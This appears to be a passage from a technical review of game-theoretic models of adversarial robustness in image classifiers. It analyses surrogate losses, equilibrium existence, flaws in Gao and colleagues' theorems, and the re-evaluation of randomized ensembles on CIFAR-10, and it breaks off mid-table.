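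In Kim and Kwon's model, the attacker's cost depends on how far it moves the inputs, and a fixed attack radius is a special case. Earlier work showed that a robust classifier and an optimal attack exist. Kim and Kwon show that the classifier and attack for a training set converge to those for the full data distribution as the training set grows. They also prove that, under conditions on the costs and the data, the optimal attack is unique for any number of labels and the robust classifier is unique for two labels. Their arguments rely on a cost that varies regularly with distance. A fixed radius is harder to handle because moving one training point slightly can end an overlap between attack regions.

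*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) covers losses that are convex in the vector of label probabilities, including cross-entropy. At least one such vector must give a finite loss for every label. The paper rewrites the learner's problem as a dual problem, which on a finite training set is convex with finitely many variables. The dual's value is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every network, whatever its architecture. The dual solution also gives a formula for an optimal classifier, but the paper assumes that the resulting function is measurable. It is measurable if the attacker's cost is continuous, but a fixed attack radius makes the cost discontinuous.

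### Turning a mixture into one model

Even if the best strategy is a mixture, the learner may prefer a single deterministic model, for example so that the same input always gets the same answer. With two labels, the threshold argument provides such a model, which is a weighted vote. Computing the exact vote may be impractical if the mixture has many members or draws random noise for each query.

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, instead fix the random draws in advance and classify by majority vote over them. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of altered inputs available to the attacker. Suppose that the randomised classifier gives the right label with probability at least 0.6 at each of N altered versions of an input. With k independent draws, the chance that the majority is wrong at a particular version is at most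 e^(−0.02k), so the chance that it is wrong at any of them is at most N times that. For a million versions, 921 draws bring this bound down to about 1%. The guarantee covers every version at once, so it holds even if the attacker knows the draws.

For images, the bound is much less useful. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and each can take up to 17 levels within a radius of 8/255, so the same calculation requires about 435,000 draws. That may be far more than necessary, since neighbouring images usually get the same label. Ahmadi and colleagues tested the method on a defence that uses random filters inside the network, and the deterministic version withstood various attacks better than the original.

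This kind of improvement is possible because a majority vote turns a 60% chance of being right into near certainty. It also turns a 40% chance into near-certain failure, so the benefit depends on how the probabilities are spread across inputs. The vote can't help in the triangle, because the right label has a probability of exactly 1/2 in each overlap, and the risk is at least 2/3 however the learner breaks the ties.

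The learner can instead average the networks' scores rather than their votes. As in the result of Bose and colleagues, a convex loss makes the average at least as good as the mixture, so the learner can merge ten networks into a single one ten times as wide. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues developed this idea in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020), showing that a game between networks can have an approximate equilibrium in single networks. This is possible even though the payoff isn't convex in the weights, because it is well behaved in the functions that the networks compute. The single network has to be wide enough to imitate a mixture of smaller ones.

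### What convex losses hide

An equilibrium reached by averaging scores is for the game with the convex surrogate loss. A classifier that is nearly optimal in that game can have the worst possible 0-1 loss.

Suppose that all inputs are at 0, half of them positive and half negative, and that the attack radius is 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an adversarial risk of 1/2 under the 0-1 loss, and no classifier does better. Now let the learner minimise the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)), the two-label version of cross-entropy, where s is the score if the input is positive and minus the score if it is negative. If the attacker leaves every input at 0, the average loss of any score function is at least log 2, or about 0.693, because the loss is convex. A score of 0 everywhere achieves this minimum.

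The score function x/100 has a surrogate loss very close to the optimum. The attacker moves positive inputs to −1 and negative inputs to 1, which gives a surrogate loss of about 0.698. But every input is then on the wrong side of 0, so the adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss is 1. Dividing x by a larger number brings the surrogate loss as close to the optimum as desired and leaves the 0-1 risk at 1.

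A convex loss is a problem because it favours a score near 0 when both labels are equally likely. Without an attacker this does no harm, because the classifier is right half the time whichever side of 0 the score falls on. But an attacker can push a score near 0 to the wrong side for both labels. The same example works for every convex loss, since a score of 0 is always a best response when the labels are equally likely.

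A loss is adversarially consistent if driving its adversarial risk towards the minimum always drives the adversarial 0-1 risk towards its minimum too. Meunier and co-authors proved in 2022 that a family of surrogates used in applications is not consistent in this sense, which Frank and Niles-Weed call alarming. This doesn't mean that training with cross-entropy always fails. In the example, the data are evenly split between the labels after the attack. If one label were clearly more likely at each point, scores that barely favour either label would be less effective at reducing the loss.

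In the triangle example, which has three labels, the best soft classifier under cross-entropy gives each of the two competing labels a probability of 1/2 at each midpoint, for a loss of log 2. No mixture can improve on this, so the duality gap is zero. Drawing labels from these probabilities gives an error of 1/2 under attack. But networks normally output the most probable label, and any rule for breaking the ties leaves an adversarial risk of at least 2/3.

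The ramp-shaped loss avoids the hedging problem in the one-point example. A score of 0 gives a loss of 1 for either label, while a score of at least ρ gives a loss of 0 for one label and 1 for the other, an average of 1/2, so the learner does better by committing to an answer. However, the ramp isn't convex, so averaging the scores of several networks may raise the loss. For networks of a fixed size, the duality gap can then reappear.

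## What does the sequential game prove about networks of a fixed size?

If the learner moves first and its weights are bounded, some network in the class has the lowest adversarial risk, and adversarial training searches for that network. Gao and colleagues proved this for networks of a given depth and width, without requiring mixtures or a zero duality gap. They also claimed that the network with the lowest adversarial risk under the margin loss has the highest adversarial accuracy in its class, which would make adversarial training a provably optimal defence. A counterexample with two data points shows that this second claim is false.

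### Proving that a best network exists

The learner chooses K parameters, each between −E and E. Input coordinates range from 0 to 1, so altered inputs have coordinates from −ε to 1 + ε. The network uses ReLU units, and the loss is continuous in the network's scores. Under these conditions, we can prove in five steps that a best network exists.

1. For a fixed network and labelled input, the loss varies continuously with the shift, and the allowed shifts include those of size exactly ε. A worst shift therefore exists.
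2. Suppose the parameters change from θ to θ′. Because the inputs and weights are bounded, the scores change by at most some constant Δ times ‖θ − θ′‖. The loss changes by at most Ψ times the change in the scores, where Ψ is √2 for both cross-entropy and the margin loss. So the loss at every altered input changes by at most κ = ΨΔ‖θ − θ′‖.
3. The worst-case loss on an input also changes by at most κ. The shift that was worst for θ costs θ′ at least the old maximum minus κ, and the same holds with θ and θ′ exchanged. Averaging over the data preserves the bound, so R(θ) and R(θ′) differ by at most κ.
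4. The adversarial risk R is therefore continuous on a compact box, so it has a minimum there, at some θ\*.
5. Let A\* pick a worst shift for each labelled input. No attack does more damage to θ\*, and a learner who commits to another network θ loses R(θ), which is at least R(θ\*). The pair (θ\*, A\*) is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The network θ\* minimises R, so it solves the adversarial training problem by definition. The constant Δ involves products of the sizes of the layers' weights and can be extremely large for a deep network, but the proof only requires Δ to be finite.

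Gao and colleagues argue slightly differently, starting with a sequence of networks whose adversarial risks approach the lowest possible value. Since the box is compact, some subsequence converges to a network θ₀ in the box. Let A₀ be a worst attack on θ₀. If the risk of θ₀ were above the lowest possible value, then by continuity A₀ would also keep the risks of later networks in the subsequence above that value by a fixed amount. This contradicts the choice of sequence, so θ₀ has the lowest possible risk. The argument doesn't need the attacks to converge, so the attacker's strategy space doesn't have to be compact.

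### What the attack function can see

The attack function that Gao and colleagues define doesn't depend on the label, but their proof uses the worst shift for each pair of input and label. This difference matters when the same input can have two labels.

For example, suppose every input is at 1/2, half the inputs belong to class 1 and half to class 2, and s(x) is the class 1 score minus the class 2 score. The margin loss is −s for class 1 and s for class 2. An attacker who doesn't see the label must move both classes to the same point, where the two losses cancel. The average loss is then 0 for every network, so the learner has no reason to prefer one over another. An attacker who sees the label can move class 1 to where s is lowest within the attack radius and class 2 to where it is highest. The adversarial training loss is then smallest when s is constant within that radius. The equilibria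 of the game as defined are therefore not always solutions to adversarial training.

Letting the attack depend on the label fixes the problem. Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) do this in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* for a related game in which the attacker alters the training data. Whether the attack depends on the label makes little difference for photographs, which seldom have two correct labels.

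Gao and colleagues make another slip when they call the space of attack functions compact in their proof of a further result about pairs of networks and best replies. The space is compact for a finite training set but not for a continuous range of inputs, as the attacks on alternating slices showed. The slip is harmless because that step needs only a convergent sequence of networks, which the box guarantees.

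A bigger problem is that the result assumes every network in the box has exactly one worst attack. This assumption never holds as stated, because every such box contains the network whose parameters are all 0. Its scores are the same everywhere, so every attack on it is equally effective. Gao and colleagues describe the assumption as true "in the generic case", meaning for typical parameters, but their argument uses it for all of them. This invalidates their extension of the mixed equilibrium to general data distributions, though the theorem of Meunier and colleagues covers that case anyway. The existence of a best network doesn't depend on the assumption.

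### An optimal attack on a whole class of networks

When the attacker moves first, Gao and colleagues consider only a finite training set, so an attack is a list of altered inputs. Let g(A) be the lowest loss that any network in the box can reach on the list A. By the argument in steps 2 and 3, g is continuous, and the lists form a compact set, so some list maximizes g, and Gao and colleagues call this list the optimal universal attack.

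"Universal" here means that the shifts don't depend on which network the learner chooses. Each image still has its own shift, whereas in some other work on adversarial examples "universal" means one perturbation added to every image. Even if the attacker publishes the list of shifts, every network in the box will have an average loss of at least the max-min value on the shifted images.

The proof supports neither part of Gao and colleagues' further claim that the attack is the best one for any input from the data distribution and for all networks in the class. A finite list does not specify how to alter new inputs, unlike the generator that Bose and colleagues trained. The attack with the best guarantee against the whole class also need not be the best attack on any particular network. In the two-by-two game, an attacker who moves first chooses attack 2 because it fools either network on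 at least half the inputs, but attack 1 would fool network 1 on all of them.

The existence proof also depends on the data being finite. If the inputs are continuous, an attacker restricted to deterministic rules may approach the best value without reaching it.

### No equilibrium does not mean no best classifier

The claim that the simultaneous game has no Nash equilibrium is easy to confuse with the claim that no network has the lowest adversarial risk. The first means that for every pair of a network and an attack, one side would gain by switching. The second means that for every network, another has a lower adversarial risk.

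The second claim implies the first, because the network in a Nash equilibrium always has the lowest adversarial risk. Every other network does at least as badly as that network against the equilibrium attack, and its worst case is at least as bad as its result against that attack.

The reverse doesn't hold in the window game, which has no pure equilibrium even though the learner has a unique best network. A window centred on c has a worst-case margin loss of 0.4 + |c|, so the best network is the window centred on 0.

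Gao and colleagues ask whether some classifier "ensures optimal robustness against any adversarial attack". Such a classifier minimizes R, and that minimum exists whether or not the simultaneous game has a Nash equilibrium, so the non-existence theorem of Pinot and colleagues doesn't rule out a best classifier. Gao and colleagues regard the question as open for networks of a fixed structure because earlier work had approached it through Nash equilibria.

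The sequential game can have a Nash equilibrium if the attacker's strategy is a plan with a reply for every network the learner might choose. Then θ\* and the plan "always reply with a worst attack" are stable, because a learner who switches to another network faces a worst attack on that network and gains nothing. Gao and colleagues cite a general theorem that a Stackelberg equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium of the sequential game, which means that the attacker's plan is optimal after every possible first move. So the same networks and attacks may have no Nash equilibrium when the players choose simultaneously but have one when the learner moves first.

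The existence theorem guarantees that a best network exists, but it doesn't limit how high that network's adversarial risk can be. Under the 0-1 loss, every network in the window game has an adversarial risk of 1, so they are all best. A larger class of networks can't have a higher optimal risk than a smaller class it contains, but its optimal risk may still be high.

*Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning* (Gao, Yu and Liu, 2023) does give a network size for robust memorisation, which means correctly labelling every point within the attack radius of each training input. For N inputs with n coordinates each, it reports that such a network can be constructed in polynomial time with a number of parameters proportional to N × n. This is possible only if inputs with different labels are far enough apart. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates each, N × n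 is about 154 million, before multiplying by the constant. The paper also reports that robust memorisation is NP-hard for certain networks, so even when a class is known to contain a good network, finding it can be hard.

### The bound on the weights is an assumption too

Gao and colleagues criticise earlier existence theorems for their assumptions about the strategy spaces, such as convex sets of distributions. Their own theorem also needs such an assumption, the box that bounds the weights. They introduce it "without loss of generality", but it does lose generality, since cross-entropy may have no minimum when the weights are unbounded. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that the parameter set is compact.

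The size of the box can also change which network is best. Suppose 60% of the data is at x = 0.9 and in class 1, 40% is at x = 0.6 and in class 2, and the attack radius is 0.1. The attacker can move class 1 inputs anywhere from 0.8 to 1 and class 2 inputs anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. These ranges don't overlap, so a threshold at 0.75 has 100% adversarial accuracy.

The network is linear and has one score for each class, w₁x + b₁ and w₂x + b₂, with all four parameters between −E and E. Its answer depends only on the difference

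s(x) = wx + b, where w = w₁ − w₂ and b = b₁ − b₂,

and it chooses class 1 where s is positive. Both w and b can take any value from −2E to 2E.

The first case is adversarial training with cross-entropy and E = 12. The network with w = 24 and b = −18 has its threshold at 0.75, and its score difference favors the correct class by at least 1.2 at every point within reach. Its adversarial risk is about 0.263. A network that misclassifies a point within reach of the class 2 inputs has a worst-case loss of at least log 2 on 40% of the data, so its risk is at least 0.277. The risk is higher still if the error is on class 1, so the network with the lowest adversarial risk makes no errors within reach of either class.

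With E = 0.1, a network can still place its threshold at 0.75, but the scores can't differ by enough to make that the best choice. The lowest risk with that threshold is about 0.688. The best network, w = b = 0.2, has a risk of about 0.669. It labels every input class 1, and its adversarial accuracy is 60%.

So both boxes contain a best network, as the theorem guarantees, but one is perfect and the other ignores the input.

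In some models, the best weights within a large enough bound are also the best among all weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies one such model, a simplified form of the architecture behind language models, and takes its minimum over weights of bounded size. Showing that this minimiser is the best among all weights takes a separate proof, which a general theorem about networks of a fixed size doesn't supply.

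The sequential game requires assumptions about the learner that are no weaker than the mixed game's. For the mixed game, Meunier and colleagues needed a compact parameter set only for an exact equilibrium, and they needed no condition on the parameters for a zero duality gap. The advantage of the sequential game is that its solution is a single network, which is what people deploy.

### Does the margin loss maximise adversarial accuracy?

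The margin loss is negative exactly when the network classifies the input correctly, so it seems well suited to the 0-1 loss. Gao and colleagues set up a second sequential game whose payoff is the 0-1 loss minus 1, with ties counted as errors. Subtracting the constant doesn't affect the equilibria. They argue that an equilibrium of the margin-loss game is also an equilibrium of this one.

The attacker's half of the argument is sound. For a given network and input, a shift that raises the margin loss cannot turn an error into a correct answer. A shift that maximizes the margin loss therefore also maximizes the 0-1 loss, which means it causes an error if any allowed shift does.

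The learner's half of the argument fails because Gao and colleagues treat the network that minimises the average margin loss as if it also minimised the number of errors. A network can lower its average loss by classifying many inputs correctly by large margins while misclassifying the rest. The two losses give consistent answers when comparing two shifts of one input, but they can conflict when comparing averages over many inputs.

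The two-point data set gives a counterexample. For w ≥ 0, the attacker moves class 1 inputs down to 0.8 and class 2 inputs up to 0.7. The worst-case margin losses are −(0.8w + b) for class 1 and 0.7w + b for class 2, so

R = −0.6(0.8w + b) + 0.4(0.7w + b) = −0.2w − 0.2b.

When w is negative, the attacker uses the opposite ends of the two ranges, and the risk is 0.4|w| − 0.2b, which is higher than at w = 0. The unique minimum is therefore at w = b = 2E, where s(x) = 2E(x + 1). This is positive at every input, so the network always outputs "class 1".

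| | Always class 1 (w = b = 2E) | Threshold at 0.75 (w = 2E, b = −1.5E) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin loss, class 1 | −3.6E | −0.1E |
| Worst-case margin loss, class 2 | 3.4E | −0.1E |
| Average over the data | −0.8E | −0.1E |
| Adversarial accuracy | 60% | 100% |

Adversarial training with the margin loss therefore selects a network with 60% adversarial accuracy, although another network in the same box has 100%. Unlike the cross-entropy result, this result does not depend on E.

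The example doesn't rely on the other slips, since the data are finite and no input has two labels. The failure also occurs in a nonlinear network. If the input first passes through a ReLU unit with a weight and a bias in the same range, minimizing the margin loss again gives a network that always outputs "class 1". The attacker doesn't cause the failure, because with an attack radius of 0, the average margin loss is −0.3w − 0.2b, which has the same minimum.

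This happens because the margin loss has no floor, so an extra unit of margin reduces the loss as much on an input that is already safe as on one that is misclassified. If a share p of the data belongs to class 1, raising the output bias b by some amount changes the adversarial risk by −(2p − 1) times that amount, regardless of the network's other parameters. When class 1 is more common, the best network therefore has b at its upper limit.

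The theorem is supposed to hold for every equilibrium, but it still fails when the classes are equal in size. With half the data at each point, the risk does not depend on b, and every network with w = 2E is optimal. One of these networks has its threshold at 0.75 and an adversarial accuracy of 100%. Another has b = 2E and always answers "class 1", so its adversarial accuracy is 50%.

This failure is more basic than that of convex surrogates on evenly split data. Here the two classes are cleanly separated, and the cross-entropy optimum is perfect once the weights are allowed to be large enough.

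### Can the theorem be repaired?

Two later papers from the same group do not correct it. In 2023, after the original paper had appeared in a journal, Gao and colleagues restated the theorem without qualification. In 2024, Liu and colleagues wrote that the margin loss can be used "similarly" in their game to find the change to the training data that most reduces the trained network's test accuracy.

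Their formal version of this remark avoids the mistake by making the attacker's payoff the accuracy itself, so the margin loss only decides whether an answer is correct. They prove that an equilibrium exists in this version. With ties counted as errors, a network that is right on an input stays right after a small enough change to its parameters. Such a change can therefore make accuracy jump up but not jump down, which is the property needed when the attacker commits first and wants accuracy to be low.

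The same substitution doesn't work when the learner leads, because the learner wants high accuracy and so needs the opposite property. A network with the highest adversarial accuracy may not exist. Suppose half the data is at 0.6 and belongs to class 1, the other half is spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and belongs to class 2, and the attack radius is again 0.1. A threshold just below 0.5 classifies all of class 1 and nearly all of class 2 correctly under attack, so adversarial accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100%. To reach 100%, a network would have to assign 0.5 to class 1 and almost every point just below it to class 2, which is impossible with continuous scores. The average margin loss still has a minimum on this data, but the network that minimises it can't have the highest adversarial accuracy, because no network does.

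On a finite training set, some network attains the highest adversarial accuracy possible for its size, even with unbounded weights, because accuracy on N inputs can take only N + 1 values. This does not establish whether minimizing a continuous loss can find such a network.

The ramp-shaped loss here falls from 1 to 0 as the margin loss drops from 0 to −ρ. Suppose θ° is a network with the highest adversarial accuracy on the training set. On each training input that θ° classifies correctly throughout the attack radius, its worst-case margin loss is below 0. We can choose ρ small enough that all of these losses are at most −ρ, which makes the adversarial ramp loss of θ° equal to its adversarial 0-1 loss.

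Now let θ′ minimise the adversarial ramp loss over a box that contains θ°. Such a θ′ exists because the ramp is continuous. The ramp is never below the 0-1 loss, so

0-1 risk of θ′ ≤ ramp risk of θ′ ≤ ramp risk of θ° = 0-1 risk of θ°.

The network θ′ therefore has the highest adversarial accuracy too. In the two-point example, any positive ρ up to 0.1E is enough.

This restores the conclusion Gao and colleagues wanted, for finite data and a different loss. However, the right ρ depends on a network the learner doesn't yet have. The ramp is also flat wherever an input is clearly classified correctly or incorrectly, so it provides little gradient for training, much like the 0-1 loss it replaces.

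### Trading robustness for accuracy

Networks trained to resist attacks usually do worse on unaltered inputs. Gao and colleagues looked for this trade-off by adding the ordinary loss to the objective of adversarial training. Write L₀(θ) for the average loss on unaltered inputs. Let θₛ minimise the adversarial risk R, and let θₜ minimise R + λL₀ for some positive weight λ. Because each network is optimal for its own objective,

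R(θₛ) ≤ R(θₜ) and R(θₜ) + λL₀(θₜ) ≤ R(θₛ) + λL₀(θₛ).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms in R gives L₀(θₜ) ≤ L₀(θₛ). So including the ordinary loss never raises the optimum's ordinary loss or lowers its adversarial risk.

This part is correct for any data set and any loss for which the two optima exist. Gao and colleagues contrast it with a well-known earlier theorem about one specially designed data set. But their result is general because it is weak. The same two-line argument applies whenever someone adds a second term to an objective, and both inequalities may be equalities. On the unbalanced two-point data with the margin loss, R and L₀ have the same minimiser, so there is no trade-off.

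Proving that adversarial training increases error on unaltered inputs requires assumptions about the data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* assumes the data come from a mixture of bell curves. It proves that, even in the limit of unlimited data, the adversarially trained model's error on unaltered inputs exceeds the lowest possible error by a fixed positive amount, except in one special case where the two are equal.

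Gao and colleagues' third claim is that, under the margin loss, θₛ has at least as high an adversarial accuracy as θₜ. They derive it from the accuracy theorem, and both fail. On the two-point data with equal classes, b affects neither R nor L₀. The network that always predicts "class 1" is then a possible θₛ, with an adversarial accuracy of 50%, while the threshold at 0.75 is a possible θₜ, with 100%.

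Gao and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't need the accuracy theorem. If a network has the highest adversarial accuracy in the box on a finite training set, then every network in the box with nearly the same parameters has the same adversarial accuracy. A small enough change to the parameters can't lower the adversarial accuracy, because inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout the attack radius stay that way. It can't raise it either, because it is already the highest in the box. Gao and colleagues assume that trained parameters are random enough to rule out exact ties, but the proof doesn't need this assumption.

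They conclude that ordinary accuracy can improve without any loss of adversarial accuracy. This argument alone doesn't show that. Ordinary accuracy on the training set is also a step function, so a small enough change leaves it the same unless some input is exactly tied between classes. A small change may improve the ordinary loss, but improving training accuracy requires a larger one.

Gao and colleagues tried larger changes on CIFAR-10, with an attack radius of 8/255. They trained two small convolutional networks, with three and four hidden layers, by adversarial training with the margin loss. They then retrained each network with the ordinary loss, allowing the parameters to change by at most 1%, 2% or 3%.

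| | Before retraining | Up to 1% | Up to 2% | Up to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, ordinary accuracy | 45.718% | 46.762% | 46.814% | 46.828% |
| Network 1, adversarial accuracy | 29.018% | 28.996% | 28.980% | 28.958% |
| Network 2, ordinary accuracy | 72.156% | 75.284% | 75.344% | 75.408% |
| Network 2, adversarial accuracy | 40.080% | 40.076% | 40.036% | 40.060% |

Ordinary accuracy rose by 1.11 points for the first network and by 3.25 for the second, while adversarial accuracy fell by at most 0.06 points. The paper's text gives the second network's gain as 2.252 points, which doesn't match its table.

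These are almost certainly results on the training images. Gao and colleagues report using 50,000 samples, which is the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the test set has 10,000 images. An accuracy of 45.718% is also impossible with 10,000 images, where each image counts for 0.01 points, but possible with 50,000, where each counts for 0.002. The second network therefore classified 1,626 more training images correctly, but 10 fewer under attack. We don't know whether it also improved on new images.

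Gao and colleagues describe the starting networks as having maximal adversarial accuracy. That assumes that the accuracy theorem holds and that training found the true minimum, and neither is safe to assume. The networks may not have finished learning. Nearly all of the gain came with the first 1% of change, and Gao and colleagues didn't compare it with the effect of the same amount of further adversarial training, which might have raised both accuracies. So the experiment shows that two particular networks could label more of their training images correctly with almost no loss of measured robustness, but it doesn't establish the best adversarial accuracy that networks of their size can reach.

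## How well do the two games match real attacks and defences?

The sequential game in which the learner moves first fits the most common case, where attackers study a network after it is deployed. Other orders of play fit narrower situations, such as an attacker who never sees the target, or a spam filter that retrains faster than spammers adapt. Mixed strategies, in which the learner picks a network at random, help only if the attacker can't see which network was picked and gets few attempts. In experiments from 2020 to 2023, the most successful mixtures gained up to about five percentage points over a single network, and the best-known mixture turned out to be worse than a single network.

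### Who moves first in practice?

| Situation | Who leads | Value that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has the deployed network | learner | min-max |
| The attacker must prepare inputs for an unseen network | attacker | max-min, as a floor |
| The learner retrains faster than attackers adapt | attacker | max-min |
| The learner secretly draws a network for each query | either | mixed value, for a single attempt |

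A company that publishes a network's weights, or ships them inside an app, moves first. Attackers can then look for the worst shift against that network, which is the inner maximum in adversarial training. A real attacker has limited time and may miss the worst shift, so the adversarial risk is an upper limit on the damage within the attack radius. An attacker who can only send queries also moves second, but must learn about the network gradually.

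If the attacker has to prepare inputs before seeing the target, the attacker leads. Pinot et al. and Meunier et al. both interpret the max-min problem as a search for an attack that works on an unknown classifier. The problem matches the learner's situation only loosely, because the owner of a real target usually trains it without seeing the attack. The max-min value is therefore only a lower bound on the damage from an optimal attack, which may do much more harm to a network that wasn't trained against it.

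An attacker can do much more damage when it can see the target network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) tested three networks that another group had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on inputs altered to fool one of the others, but its accuracy fell to zero on inputs altered to fool it. Ordinary networks share more weaknesses, and attacks transfer between them easily, so an attacker loses less by not seeing the target.

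Hardly any real contests are literally simultaneous, but the simultaneous game is still a reasonable model when neither side knows what the other has chosen. With mixed strategies, the order of play also doesn't change the value of the game.

### A learner who retrains often

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that when both sides keep adapting, the relative speed of their updates decides who leads. In one of their examples, a spam filter retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their messages once a week. Each message faces updated filters for nearly the whole week, so a sensible spammer picks the one that will do best after the filter has reacted, which makes the spammer the leader. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammers tailor their messages to it and the filter leads.

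Zrnic and colleagues prove that, with simple learning rules, if one side updates much more often than the other, the learner's average loss approaches its loss at the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. The proofs assume, among other things, that the learner's loss is convex in its parameters, which is not true of deep networks.

Moving second is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game, so a learner should retrain faster than attackers adapt if it can. This is realistic for an online platform that monitors its own traffic, but much less so for image classifiers, because finding a new shift for one image takes far less work than retraining a network.

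Retraining can increase a slow learner's loss. In the window game, the margin loss is −0.6 for a learner who moves second and 0.4 for one who commits to the best window. A slow learner who keeps fitting the window to the last attack has a loss of 1.4 after each of the attacker's replies. The learner puts the window at −1, the attacker moves to 1, the learner moves the window to 1, and the attacker moves back.

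This problem is an example of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) distinguishes two goals, stability and optimality. A model is stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces. In general, neither property implies the other.

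With adversarial examples, a stable network and the attack chosen in response to it are best replies to each other, so they form a pure Nash equilibrium. Retraining therefore can't settle in a game that has no pure Nash equilibrium. If it does settle, the resulting network is optimal, as is every network in a Nash equilibrium of this game.

The known guarantees that retraining will settle require the data to change smoothly with the model, but an attacker doesn't react smoothly. In the window game, moving the window from just right of 0 to just left of it sends the attacker from one end of the range to the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that a learner who can simulate the attacker's reaction doesn't have to wait for it. Adversarial training simulates the reaction by running an attack on each candidate network before deployment.

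### What a secret draw requires

A learner with an optimal mixture can publish the probabilities, but each draw has to stay secret until the attacker has committed to an input. That rules out mixtures that run on the attacker's device. An attacker with a copy of the software could see which network was drawn, or keep restarting until a convenient one was. The mixture would then be no better than its best member.

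On a server, the draw must also be independent of the input, and attackers must be unable to influence it. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this assumption crucial. The learner also needs a new draw for each query, because otherwise the attacker can use the answers to earlier queries to help work out which network will answer the next one.

Even when all this holds, the guarantee is an average over draws. Suppose an altered input fools the mixture with probability 1/2. An attacker who needs only one success, for example to get malware past a filter, can submit the input five times. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 1/32, or about 97%.

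*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of attacker. If the classifier labels an input correctly with probability p on each query, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. When p is 99%, the classifier is right on 100 queries in a row only about 37% of the time. The attacker needs to know nothing about the network except the label it returns for each query.

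They compared this with a classifier that makes its random choices once and reuses them. On a given input, the fixed version is either always right or always wrong. The chance that it is right, over the initial choice, is still p, but repeating the input doesn't lower it.

Lucas and colleagues experimented with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results to estimate how often the vote goes wrong. The attacker only resubmitted the unaltered image. The randomised version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with the 100 copies per vote that the original method used, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed level.

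A patient attacker can also change the shift between attempts. With enough attempts, the attacker succeeds on every input for which some allowed shift fools some member of the mixture, so the mixture is at most as robust as its least robust member. Against a single network, extra attempts do not help an attacker who knows the network, because either some allowed shift works the first time or none ever does.

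If the defender drew one network in secret and kept it, repeating an attack would be useless, but attackers would have time to find out which network it is.

Repetition matters less if the attacker can't retry freely, for instance because the system locks an account after a few failures. It also matters less if the learner's real goal is good average performance. An email provider may want to know what share of millions of spam messages gets through, and the expected loss measures that correctly.

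The mixed game's payoff assumes one draw per input, which doesn't hold when an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attacker gets N independent draws and needs only one success, the payoff is no longer linear in the mixture, so the theorem's proof, which depends on that linearity, no longer applies. This objection concerns the theorem's assumption and doesn't count against any method of training mixtures.

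### The first mixture and its re-evaluation

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues tested a simple mixture of two networks. They trained the first by adversarial training, altered the training images to fool it, and trained the second in the ordinary way on the altered images. The mixture used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The idea was that shifts that fool one network would not fool the other.

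On CIFAR-10, with an attack radius of 8/255, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under attack, compared with 0.42 for the first network alone. On unaltered images, the mixture's accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.83. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, accuracy under attack rose from 0.26 to 0.40. The test was meant to be demanding, so the attack used the mixture's exact probabilities and ran for 100 steps, five times as many as in training.

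Pinot and colleagues also proved a theorem in favour of such mixtures. In their penalised game, any classifier improves if the learner sometimes replaces it with the best reply to the attack on it. This relies on the penalty for altering an input. An attack that fools only the second network succeeds with probability 0.2, so it isn't worth carrying out if the penalty is more than 0.2 errors. With these probabilities, the theorem applies only if the penalty is between 0.2 and 0.8. The attack in the experiment carried no penalty, so the theorem didn't predict the result.

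Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the mixture in 2022 and tested it with a stronger attack. With two copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, they first reproduced the apparent gain. The mixture scored 61.1% under the original kind of test, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network. Under the stronger test it scored 40.7%, worse than the single network. They found the same pattern with five architectures and on four datasets.

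The original test overestimated accuracy because it searched for shifts that raised the average surrogate loss of the two networks. A shift can raise that average without making either network misclassify the input, even when another allowed shift would. Searching harder, with ten random restarts, didn't fix this. The measured accuracy rose slightly, to 63.0%, because a higher average loss did not mean more errors.

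Arithmetic shows that 61.1% was impossible. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that the second network in this method has no robustness, so every input has an allowed shift that fools it. Let a be the adversarial accuracy of the first network and w ≥ 1/2 the probability of drawing it.

- On the share a of inputs where nothing fools the first network, the attacker fools the second, and the mixture is right with probability at most w.
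- On the remaining inputs, the attacker fools the first network, and the mixture is right with probability at most 1 − w.

The mixture's adversarial accuracy is therefore at most aw + (1 − a)(1 − w). Dbouk and Shanbhag used a w of about 0.9, so with a = 0.457 the limit is 46.5%, less than one point above the single network's accuracy. For the mixture from 2020, with a = 0.42 and w = 0.8, the limit is about 45%, not 55%.

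The last column below gives the limit under the best possible choice of w. This limit is the higher of 50% and the first network's accuracy, and every score from the original kind of test is above it.

| CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Single network | Mixture, original test | Mixture, stronger test | Limit for any w |
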